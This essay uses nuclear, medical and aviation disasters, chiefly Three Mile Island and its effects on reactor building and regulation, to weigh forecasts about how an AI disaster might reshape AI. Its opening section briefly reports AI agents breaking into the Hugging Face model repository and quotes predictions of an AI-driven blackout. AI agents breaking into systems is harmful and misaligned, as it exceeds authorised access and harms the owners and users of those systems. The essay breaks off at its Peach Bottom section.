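# Disasters that redirected other technologies, and what they imply for AI

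## What does it mean for a disaster to redirect a technology?

Some technological disasters led governments to pass new laws, companies to cancel projects, and engineers, doctors or airline staff to change how they worked. Examples include the accidents at the nuclear power stations of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Others are thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States. A similar change occurred without a disaster in 2014, when the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments because officials feared an accident. These experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as easier spread between mammals.

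Researchers, executives and policy analysts now use such cases to predict what a serious accident would do to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a November 2026 interview with the Guardian, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries behind today's neural networks, likened that summer's break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to Three Mile Island. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, he was referring to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the prediction he then made: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl."

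Hinton described an AI-driven attack, not a nuclear accident. It would cause a vast brownout or stop the financial system for a week. He thought people would recover, but that it would make world leaders other than Donald Trump take notice. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports his call for an independent regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, developers would have to show the regulator that its benefits outweigh its harms.

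Others fear the reaction more than they hope for it. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a March commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that one large incident could turn the public against AI, bring on heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States (full text in Just Security, 2025). Its evidence comes from nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The commentary also cites a statistical association between Three Mile Island and a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before.

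Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said there is a real risk that AI will have a moment like the burning of the German airship Hindenburg in 1937. Futurism quoted him as saying of airships, "it was a dead technology from that point on".

Hinton and CNAS disagree about whether the reaction would be welcome, but both assume that a visible disaster changes what happens next. Hinton treats Three Mile Island as a warning that was not enough to wake people up, so a Chernobyl has to follow, while CNAS says it broke American enthusiasm for reactors. If CNAS is right about the history and Hinton is right about the analogy, the break-in at Hugging Face should do to AI what Three Mile Island supposedly did to nuclear power, even without an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

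### Slowed, consolidated, reshaped

A disaster can "redirect" a technology in at least three senses. It may have slowed the technology, which shows up as fewer reactors ordered, fewer drugs brought to trial, or fewer or smaller training runs for AI models. It may have consolidated the technology, so that fewer organisations are able or allowed to build it, for instance because only large firms can afford to comply with new safety rules. Or it may have changed the rules and methods for developing and using the technology, as when airlines carry as many passengers as before but search them quite differently.

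These outcomes can occur together, sometimes with opposing effects. Strict rules, for example, may drive out small firms but make customers trust the remaining ones, so that the industry grows. The distinction matters for the AI debate because CNAS fears a slowdown, whereas Hinton's regulator would first reshape the industry. A past disaster that led to one of these outcomes is poor evidence that an AI disaster would lead to the other.

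Four features help to explain why some disasters have such effects, two of the disaster itself and two of the field in which it happens. Visibility is how quickly and how widely people outside the responsible organisation learn of the harm. Attribution is whether those who must act are satisfied that they know which technology and which organisation caused it. Industry structure covers the number of firms, the length and cost of their projects, and how far they share one reputation, as reactor operators do when an accident at one plant frightens people living near the others. State interest is what a government stands to gain or lose, militarily or economically, if the technology is held back.

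### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call disasters of this kind focusing events. John Kingdon used the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it so that researchers could measure such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time.

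The word "potential" is there because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw. It also allows for warning shots, events that do little or no harm themselves but make a much larger danger believable. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot.

Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention is not enough. He pictured policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream holds the national mood, the demands of interest groups and the balance of parties. Occasionally the three meet and open a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016)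 add that most windows close unused, and stress that the solution may have to exist before the problem draws attention, because attention moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch.

In 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska, and television showed oil-covered animals in what viewers thought of as wilderness. Congress, long deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. The grounding supplied the problem and the pictures changed the public mood, while the legislative fight was already under way. In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could send such pictures live. He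 also suspects that a spill in an already industrial harbour would have shocked people less.

Birkland has become more cautious about his own theory. In the 2019 paper he calls his early account "rather mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". He now argues that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new politics by themselves. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, he concedes that his first models looked at the attributes of the event and left out the state of the policy and politics streams. That is a good reason to weigh industry structure and state interest alongside the size of a disaster. It also gives Hinton some reason to campaign now, before an AI Chernobyl has happened, because a proposal for an AI regulator has a better chance if it already exists than if officials must invent it in the week of a blackout.

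Birkland describes how people who dislike the likely reforms slow the process down until alarm gives way to discussion of what the remedies would cost. Even if a law passes, it may change little. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many measures passed after disasters only send more money to existing institutions. A new law is therefore weak evidence that a technology has changed course, and it is better to look at what firms and laboratories did afterwards.

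### Separating the disaster from everything else

The hard part is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the technology without the disaster, but three checks narrow down the possibilities.

To judge whether a disaster redirected a technology, we need to know the trend before it. For example, utilities might order forty reactors in one year, thirty in the next and twenty in the year after. If a reactor then melts down and they order ten, orders have halved, but ten is also what we would expect from the earlier trend. Comparing only the years before and after the accident would attribute to it a decline that had already begun.

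The next step is to find countries or firms that the disaster did not touch. If orders drop by ten in the country of the accident and by eight in a similar country where few people heard of it, the estimated effect of the accident is a drop of two, provided that orders in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But news of famous disasters reaches everybody, and if it frightens the comparison country as well, the estimate will be too small. Comparing countries can still help explain why their responses differed. Birkland notes that Fukushima revived arguments over nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and that different countries reached different conclusions. Since the accident was the same for all of them, differences between the countries must explain at least part of this.

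The remaining check is for other causes, such as a recession, a cheaper competitor or a law already in preparation. Wooldridge's example of the Hindenburg shows why this check matters. Britain had given up its airship programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, and Pan American opened a transatlantic aeroplane service in 1939, two years after the Hindenburg fire. The fire may well have hastened the end of the passenger airship, but the airship was in trouble regardless because a better competitor was about to arrive. Anyone who uses the Hindenburg as a precedent for AI needs to identify a comparable competitor to AI.

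CNAS's nuclear figures need the same scrutiny. CNAS does not say how reactor orders were changing before 1979, and its two opinion figures are roughly a decade apart, so they cannot show whether opinion shifted at the time of the accident or earlier. The 72 percent figure may hold up under closer study, but for now it shows only an association.

### Disasters that changed little

Another problem is selection bias, which studying a single case more carefully can't fix. Three Mile Island and thalidomide are famous partly because things changed afterwards, so a collection of famous disasters will tend to overrepresent those that led to change. To learn how often disasters redirect technologies, one would need to include the forgotten ones as well.

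School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom lead to new policy, according to DeLeo and colleagues. They suggest that where an issue is already bitterly contested, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to deny space to the other. Other disasters have little influence because the public doesn't know about them. In 1957, a waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, contaminating a wide area and forcing thousands of people from their homes. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion only in 1989, so it could not turn the public against nuclear power at the time.

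Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. The 2021 article found that many disasters fail to produce the mobilisation that usually accompanies a changed agenda, and that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates rather than after single events. Both findings can be true if disasters commonly lead to talk but not to action. The finding about accumulation also fits Hinton's picture of a lesser accident followed by a greater one better than it fits the idea of a single decisive catastrophe.

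The well-known cases can still show how a disaster redirects a technology, who brings the change about, and under what conditions, but they provide very little evidence of how likely the next disaster is to do so. Comparisons within a case, such as between countries that reacted differently to the same accident, suffer less from selection bias because they include countries that did nothing. Officials imposed the gain-of-function pause without a disaster, so one may doubt how far disasters are needed at all.

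### What the nuclear analogy can support

Nuclear technology supplies more of these comparisons than any other field. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by subject: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Accidents play a modest part, since most of the works are about the atomic bomb, arms control or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only the works on domestic regulation, a relatively new group, draw mainly on reactor safety and similar fields, from which they take liability rules, safety culture and systems for reporting incidents.

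Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is software, so inspectors cannot count it as they count fissile material. It develops faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. No event has produced agreement about AI's dangers as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. She still finds the comparison valuable because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, offers lessons about approaches that fail, and makes radical proposals possible to discuss.

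One of Hatz's examples is a policy window that opened and closed depending on state interests. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered handing atomic technology to an international body, an idea that would have looked naive at any other time. The United States put its version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the plan failed. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

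Her defence is persuasive for the uses she describes, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Prediction does require this. Hinton and CNAS use an accident in one industry to forecast a reaction in another, so differences in visibility, ownership and speed weaken their forecasts. Hatz also passes on two warnings from the works she reviewed, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that nuclear history happened only once, so any lesson from it rests on a single case. Adding cases from medicine, aviation and biology eases the second difficulty, but it means comparing things that are less alike.

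The six cases differ considerably in the harm they did, and for some the harm is disputed. For Chernobyl, CNAS (2023) gives estimates ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of premature deaths from radiation.

| Case | Date | Harm | Field affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | On sale from 1957, withdrawn from 1961 | Thousands of children born with malformed limbs and other defects | Medicines |
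| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | Partial meltdown of one reactor; no immediate deaths | Nuclear power |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Reactor explosion and large release of radiation; estimates from hundreds to tens of thousands of premature deaths | Nuclear power |
| 11 September attacks | September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 people killed | Aviation, surveillance, research on dangerous pathogens |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | Reactor accident after a tsunami, in the same top class of the international scale as Chernobyl | Nuclear power |
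| Gain-of-function moratorium | October 2014 | No outbreak; officials acted on the risk of one | Research on pathogens |

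## Did Three Mile Island end reactor building in the United States?

American utilities placed their last reactor order of the twentieth century in 1978. From 1980 to 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued no construction permits. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, after the last order but before the permits stopped. CNAS and many others blame the accident for the long halt.

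### The accident and its audience

Metropolitan Edison, a local utility, ran two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Steam generators remove heat from the water that circulates through the reactor, so the reactor began to warm up. It shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

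The operators did not realise this. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, where the fuel is. They relied on the level in a connected tank, which read high because steam in the reactor was pushing water into it. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were replacing what leaked out. Part of the core ran dry, and about half of it melted. The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?*

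Little radiation escaped. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites official estimates that people around Harrisburg received 1.7 millirem on average, less than they would get from natural sources in two days. The highest dose outside the plant was about 83 millirem, roughly the dose from two mammograms.

News of the accident spread much further than the radiation. The NRC learned of it three hours after it began, and it was on the national morning news two hours later, according to a course page from Bowdoin College (2020). Metropolitan Edison at first called the accident minor, and one of its spokesmen ruled out any risk of a meltdown. The NRC then said that a meltdown was possible. In *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored, Walker (2004) uses remarks from each day as chapter headings, including "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for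 Thursday and "Going to Hell in a Handbasket" for Friday. That Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, and many later said they went because of the conflicting information.

Many Americans had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that covers it up. It opened in more than six hundred cinemas on 16 March, 12 days before the accident. In one scene a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, visited the plant on 1 April. Poberejsky and Gex repeat an anecdote that he privately thought the accident minor but would not say so publicly because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party.

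### What happened to public opinion

Americans had once been relaxed about nuclear power. Walker cites a 1956 poll in which 69 percent had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community, and a 1960 survey in which 64 percent wanted atomic power to produce electricity and 6 percent did not. Opposition grew during the 1970s. In polls collected by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, about 60 percent of Americans favoured building more plants shortly before the accident and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45 percent were on each side. Support recovered within a few months, then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage.

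These polls help fill the gap between CNAS's figures for the early 1970s and 1984. Their questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but opposition seems to have risen by more than twenty points in the two decades before the accident and by about fifteen points within days of it. Opposition took another five years to reach nearly two-thirds, and during that time utilities were also asking customers to pay for abandoned plants. The accident shifted opinion quickly, but it is less clear whether that stopped anyone from building a reactor, because utilities ordered the reactors and had almost stopped doing so by then.

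### A decline that had already begun

The boom in reactor orders before the decline depended partly on prices that could not last. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. Walker writes that the company expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities rushed to order reactors in the late 1960s, so a forecast that extends the trend from those years will make any later slowdown look dramatic.

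*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman 2011) makes the fullest case that the accident came too late to be the main cause of the decline in reactor building. Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, and about 40 percent of those cancellations came before 1979. Utilities were already placing few new orders before the accident, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

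That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1974 may have kept the project going until 1980, then cancelled it because of the accident. And if 40 percent of cancellations came before 1979, 60 percent came later. Koomey and Hultman therefore also need to explain why utilities would have kept cancelling reactors without Three Mile Island.

Their main explanation is that Americans' electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had expected. It grew by about 7 percent a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 percent a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. At 7 percent, demand doubles in ten years, but at 3 percent it grows by only about a third. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972 to meet the demand it expected in 1982 could find that it didn't need the reactor.

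The effect shows up in reserve margins, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 percent, but the national margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. This is the strongest part of the argument because the surplus appeared five years before the accident, and an industry with too many power stations has little reason to order more.

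High interest rates, which reached about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, added to the industry's difficulties. Nuclear plants cost a lot to build and comparatively little to run, so their owners borrow heavily for years before selling any electricity. Koomey and Hultman also blame the industry for starting some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, which made costly changes likely. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent generators, so investors, instead of customers, began to bear the risk of cost overruns.

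People in the nuclear field said much the same at the time. Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, argued in January 1980 that slower growth in demand had undermined the case for new plants. A spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, said that utilities were overcommitted after the oil embargo. In 1978, the year before the accident, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a book subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

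Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders, though they doubt anyone will ever be able to divide the blame exactly. They accept that the accident made some unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build. In *Three Mile Island*, written after Fukushima, Hultman and Koomey (2013) extend the argument to other countries, pointing out that the nuclear industry worldwide was already struggling to compete before the Fukushima accident.

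### An estimate of 200 missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex, of Northwestern University, reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that without the accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors today, or three times as many as it has. They also blame the accident for halting innovation in nuclear technology.

Their method, called synthetic control, is a more elaborate version of comparing the country of the accident with a country it did not touch. No single country resembles the United States closely enough, so they combine several. They give each country a weight, and choose the weights so that the combined figure comes as close as possible to the American one before 1979. The same mixture then stands in for an America without the accident:

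effect in a given year = actual US reactors − (weight of country A × reactors in A + weight of country B × reactors in B + …)

The table shows their results.

| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | 29 more than synthetic |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | 3 more |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 fewer |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 fewer |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 fewer |
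| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 fewer |

The real and synthetic fleets were almost the same size in 1980, but during the 1970s the synthetic fleet had gained 67 reactors and the real one 41. The comparison countries were therefore already expanding faster than the United States, as we would expect from Koomey and Hultman's account. If that difference in pace had continued after 1980, much of the later gap between the fleets would have opened even without the accident.

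The choice of countries also pushes the estimate upwards. Poberejsky and Gex leave out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries also restricted reactor building, which would contaminate the comparison. That is reasonable for Sweden, since Three Mile Island prompted its 1980 referendum on nuclear power. But if Belgium or Spain stopped for reasons of their own, they show that a nuclear programme can stop without an accident at home, and leaving them out hides that possibility.

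The countries that remain, above all France, Japan and the Soviet Union, had governments that promoted or directly ran their nuclear programmes. None of them has ever had close to 284 reactors, so the calculation must scale up smaller programmes rather than average them, which magnifies whatever those countries did after 1979. The comparison period also includes the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, which some historians regard as the real break in reactor building.

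The scenario also has an economic problem. By 1990 the synthetic United States has 85 more reactors than the real one, which had far more generating capacity than it needed for much of the 1980s. Poberejsky and Gex hold total electricity generation at its actual level and let the additional nuclear power replace oil, then coal, then gas. Utilities would therefore have had to retire working power stations to make room for expensive new ones, at a time when few utilities worried about carbon dioxide.

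The claim about innovation rests on one category of patents that Poberejsky and Gex examine, those for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources". About 250 a year appeared before the accident and about 30 in 1980, and the number stayed below 50 for twenty years. They compare this category with a synthetic version built from the other kinds of nuclear patent, none of which fell so sharply, and find a shortfall of roughly 340 patents by 2020.

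The category that collapsed is a poor measure of progress in reactors, because it covers devices such as batteries that draw electricity from radioactive material. Patents on nuclear reactors and on nuclear power plants belong to two other categories, and neither collapsed. American spending on nuclear research did fall steeply from its 1979 peak, and much of the fall was in breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Carter had been trying to cancel the main American breeder project since 1977 because he feared it would spread material for nuclear weapons.

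Poberejsky and Gex find that reactors were larger in years with more such patents, and infer that without the accident new reactors would now produce about 4,000 megawatts each instead of about 1,250. They admit that it is extremely hard to establish how patents affect reactor size. Yet about 70 percent of the missing nuclear capacity in their estimate comes from these larger reactors, and the rest from additional ones. They also estimate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution, and nearly half of that figure depends on the larger reactors.

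### Orders, permits and finished plants

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A utility ordered a reactor from a manufacturer, applied to the NRC for a construction permit, built the plant, and then obtained an operating licence. The process could take more than ten years, so the same change in utilities' plans shows up at different times in counts of orders, permits and licences.

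| What one counts | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Very few after the mid-1970s, the last in 1978 (Koomey and Hultman) | None for decades |
| Construction permits | About 11 a year, with a peak of 23 in 1974 (Poberejsky and Gex) | None from 1980 to 2011 |
| Finished plants | 94 reactors under construction in March 1979 (Poberejsky and Gex) | 52 finished, 42 cancelled |

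Measured by orders, the decline in reactor building began before Three Mile Island. The strongest evidence for blaming the accident is that permits stopped almost exactly when it happened. But the NRC can issue permits only to companies that want to build, and the permits of the late 1970s went to projects that utilities had planned years earlier. With almost no new orders coming in, permits would eventually have run out anyway.

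Poberejsky and Gex reply that 94 reactors were still under construction when the accident happened, so investors cannot suddenly have lost interest. This overlooks the delay between ordering a reactor and building it. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the 52 reactors they finished were all ordered in 1973 or earlier. The construction under way in 1979 therefore reflects what utilities wanted before the oil embargo.

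Reactor building did not end in 1979 if we count finished plants. Utilities completed those 52 reactors and brought most of them into service during the 1980s, so the United States produced much more nuclear power ten years after the accident than before it. CNAS's figure of a 72 percent decline in reactor construction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counts, because construction starts would fall for years while the number of operating reactors rose.

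We cannot tell from these counts whether utilities would have started ordering reactors again in the late 1980s or 1990s without the accident. The accident may have done its greatest damage by making a revival harder, but to test that we would need a period in which new reactors made commercial sense and utilities still refused to order them.

### The plants that were half-built

The evidence that the accident was to blame is stronger for reactors already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex count only three that utilities abandoned during construction before 1979, and 32 between 1980 and 1984. Even Koomey and Hultman see a possible effect of the accident in their data. Plants begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to finish, perhaps because they were just far enough along in 1979 for new safety rules to force expensive alterations.

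High interest rates made every delay more expensive. A utility that had spent $1 billion and was paying 15 percent interest owed another $150 million for each year the plant stood unfinished. The accident and the economy therefore worsened each other's effects, and utilities often cited both when they cancelled plants. Patel (2018) collected many of their explanations in *THE BIG PICTURE*. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, on which they had spent an estimated $10 billion.

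In a few cases the link to the accident is direct. A sister company of Metropolitan Edison abandoned its Forked River plant, in New Jersey, in 1980, when it was less than 6 percent complete. The company cited financial difficulties that stemmed from Three Mile Island and uncertainty about what the NRC would demand. Shoreham, on Long Island, was finished in 1984 but never sold any electricity. Public opposition had grown after the accident, and the county decided that it could not safely evacuate the area in an emergency. The plant, which its owner had announced in 1965 at a price of $75 million, cost customers about $6 billion.

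Elsewhere the accident was one cause among several. Cincinnati Gas & Electric gave up its Zimmer plant in 1984, when it was 97 percent complete, because meeting new NRC requirements would have cost another $1.5 billion. But Zimmer also had defective welds, and a private investigator had exposed the NRC's failure to inspect them. The owner of the Midland plant in Michigan blamed changing safety rules, but critics blamed the owner's management, and a major industrial partner had already withdrawn.

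The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, which cancelled more reactors than almost any other utility, mainly cited weak demand for electricity. It dropped two at Phipps Bend in 1982 after aluminium plants in the region closed. That year, a public power agency in Washington State stopped work on two reactors because it could not sell enough bonds, and it later defaulted on $2.2 billion of debt. These projects would probably have failed even without the Three Mile Island accident.

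The accident also changed how the surviving plants operated, because it led operators to police one another and the government to reorganise the NRC. It seems to have been a strong cause of cancellation for projects already in trouble and a weak one for healthy projects. I don't think the evidence shows that it stopped as many as 200 reactors from being built, but a utility with a half-finished plant and a worried county government had good reason to blame Three Mile Island.

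### The return of Unit 1

The history of Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted, helps show how long the accident's influence lasted. Metropolitan Edison needed six years to restart it because of technical complications, lawsuits and opposition from local activists. It then ran from 1985 until 20 September 2019. Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022) explain in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* that it closed 15 years before its licence expired because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. Pennsylvania also gave nuclear plants none of the support that it gave to renewable energy. In a March 2019 poll, 55 percent of the state's voters thought that nuclear power should be part of its long-term energy plans. Most people had no strong opinion about the closure.

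The reactor's owner, Constellation Energy, is now restarting it to meet demand for electricity. In 2024 the company agreed to sell Microsoft all of the reactor's output for 20 years to supply data centres, and renamed the reactor the Crane Clean Energy Center. The deal covers 835 megawatts, about twice what the city of Pittsburgh needs, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. The federal government has lent the project $1 billion.

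Connecting the plant to the grid threatened to delay the restart until 2031. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In July the NRC allowed the company to store fresh fuel on the site. Eric Epstein, who directs the local group Three Mile Island Alert, told The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026) that nobody buys fuel unless they expect to get the licence. He called the restart a done deal, which the NRC denies.

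The NRC (2026) is also issuing construction permits again. It has granted three for advanced reactors this year, including the first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. At Three Mile Island, the NRC finished its environmental review of the restart in late September and found no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). It still has to rule on an exemption and three licence amendments, which would let Unit 1 run until April 2034. Constellation expects to restart the reactor in 2027 and wants to keep it running until 2054.

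## How did American reactor operators come to police each other after 1979?

Three Mile Island's effect on how Americans run reactors is clearer than its effect on how many they built. Walker calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Afterwards the government rewrote its rules for operators, and the companies that owned reactors set up a private body to inspect and grade the plants.

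### What the Kemeny Commission found

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate it under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission (1979) reported on 30 October. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, was that people had caused the accident more than equipment had.

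Metropolitan Edison had trained its operators as the NRC required, but the commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called the NRC's standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. A historical paper, *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that an operator needed only a high-school education, two years' experience in a power plant, one year's experience in a nuclear plant, and a score of 70 percent in the licensing exam. Training covered daily routines and minor faults but hardly touched serious accidents.

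The commission also criticised how the NRC handled known dangers. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, its findings on the agency, staff could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants. A company could then get its licence without solving the problem, and nobody else had a firm deadline for solving it. The NRC also had no systematic way to decide which older plants needed improvement. Its many regulations encouraged companies to concentrate on meeting the rules, even where that did not make a plant safe.

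### What the NRC changed

After the accident the NRC raised the pass mark for operators to 80 percent and required each shift to have an adviser with engineering training. Companies had to give operators more practice on simulators, and in 1993 the NRC issued a regulation requiring systematic training.

It also required plans for evacuating people within about ten miles of a plant. Once a company declares an emergency, it must be able to alert state and local officials within 15 minutes. An owner could not get a full licence without a workable evacuation plan, which is how the county kept Shoreham from opening.

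In control rooms, the NRC required instruments that showed whether a relief valve had closed, and told companies to review the layout of their panels. Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, still had unfinished control-room improvements ten years after the accident, according to a status list that the NRC filed with a letter from its director of enforcement (Lieberman, 1989). The plant's owner decided which were "safety significant" and therefore had to be finished before the reactors restarted.

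The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more authority, especially in emergencies. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, doubts that either arrangement would have mattered much, because reorganising an agency does not change its officials' incentives. Devanney supports nuclear power, but some of its critics were just as disappointed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to pressure and left the industry to regulate itself.

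### How INPO inspects a plant

The Kemeny Commission argued in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that meeting government rules did not guarantee safety, so the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities had already announced a plan for an organization to do this, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

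INPO's staff and the utilities write its standards together and set them higher than the law requires. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant about every two years. The team included INPO employees as well as operators and engineers on loan from other utilities, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. It watched the plant's crews respond to simulated emergencies and, where possible, shut down, refuel and restart a reactor. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits and sent larger teams to plants that perform badly.

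At the end of a visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive to go through the plant's strengths and weaknesses. The chief executive also receives the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The company must say how it will correct each weakness, and the next team checks whether it has done so.

INPO and its members keep the reports and grades confidential, and agree to keep them out of lawsuits and not to use them for commercial advantage. They do this because employees will talk more frankly about mistakes if their words do not end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. Confidentiality also means that a plant's neighbours cannot learn its grade, and outside researchers cannot easily check whether the grades are fair.

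According to INPO's 2007 account, its grades grew out of a 1983 workshop at which chief executives received indicators of each station's performance. The board then decided that INPO should assess every plant after each visit and share the result privately with that plant's chief executive. Other descriptions often say that INPO's president reads out every plant's grade at an annual meeting of chief executives. It is therefore unclear how much the executives learn about each other's grades, though they do meet every year and sit on INPO's board.

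A poor grade can also cost a utility money. Most of the utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own collectively, and have told INPO to share its reports with the insurer. The results affect their premiums, according to the section INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

If a company still does not respond, INPO's president takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never done this. INPO lacks the NRC's power to shut a plant. If INPO discovers that a company has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

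### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric, shows how these stages worked with a company that resisted. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of the company's board a twelve-page history of INPO's dealings with the plant. Austin (1988), writing on the company's behalf, forwarded the confidential history to the NRC, and it entered a government archive.

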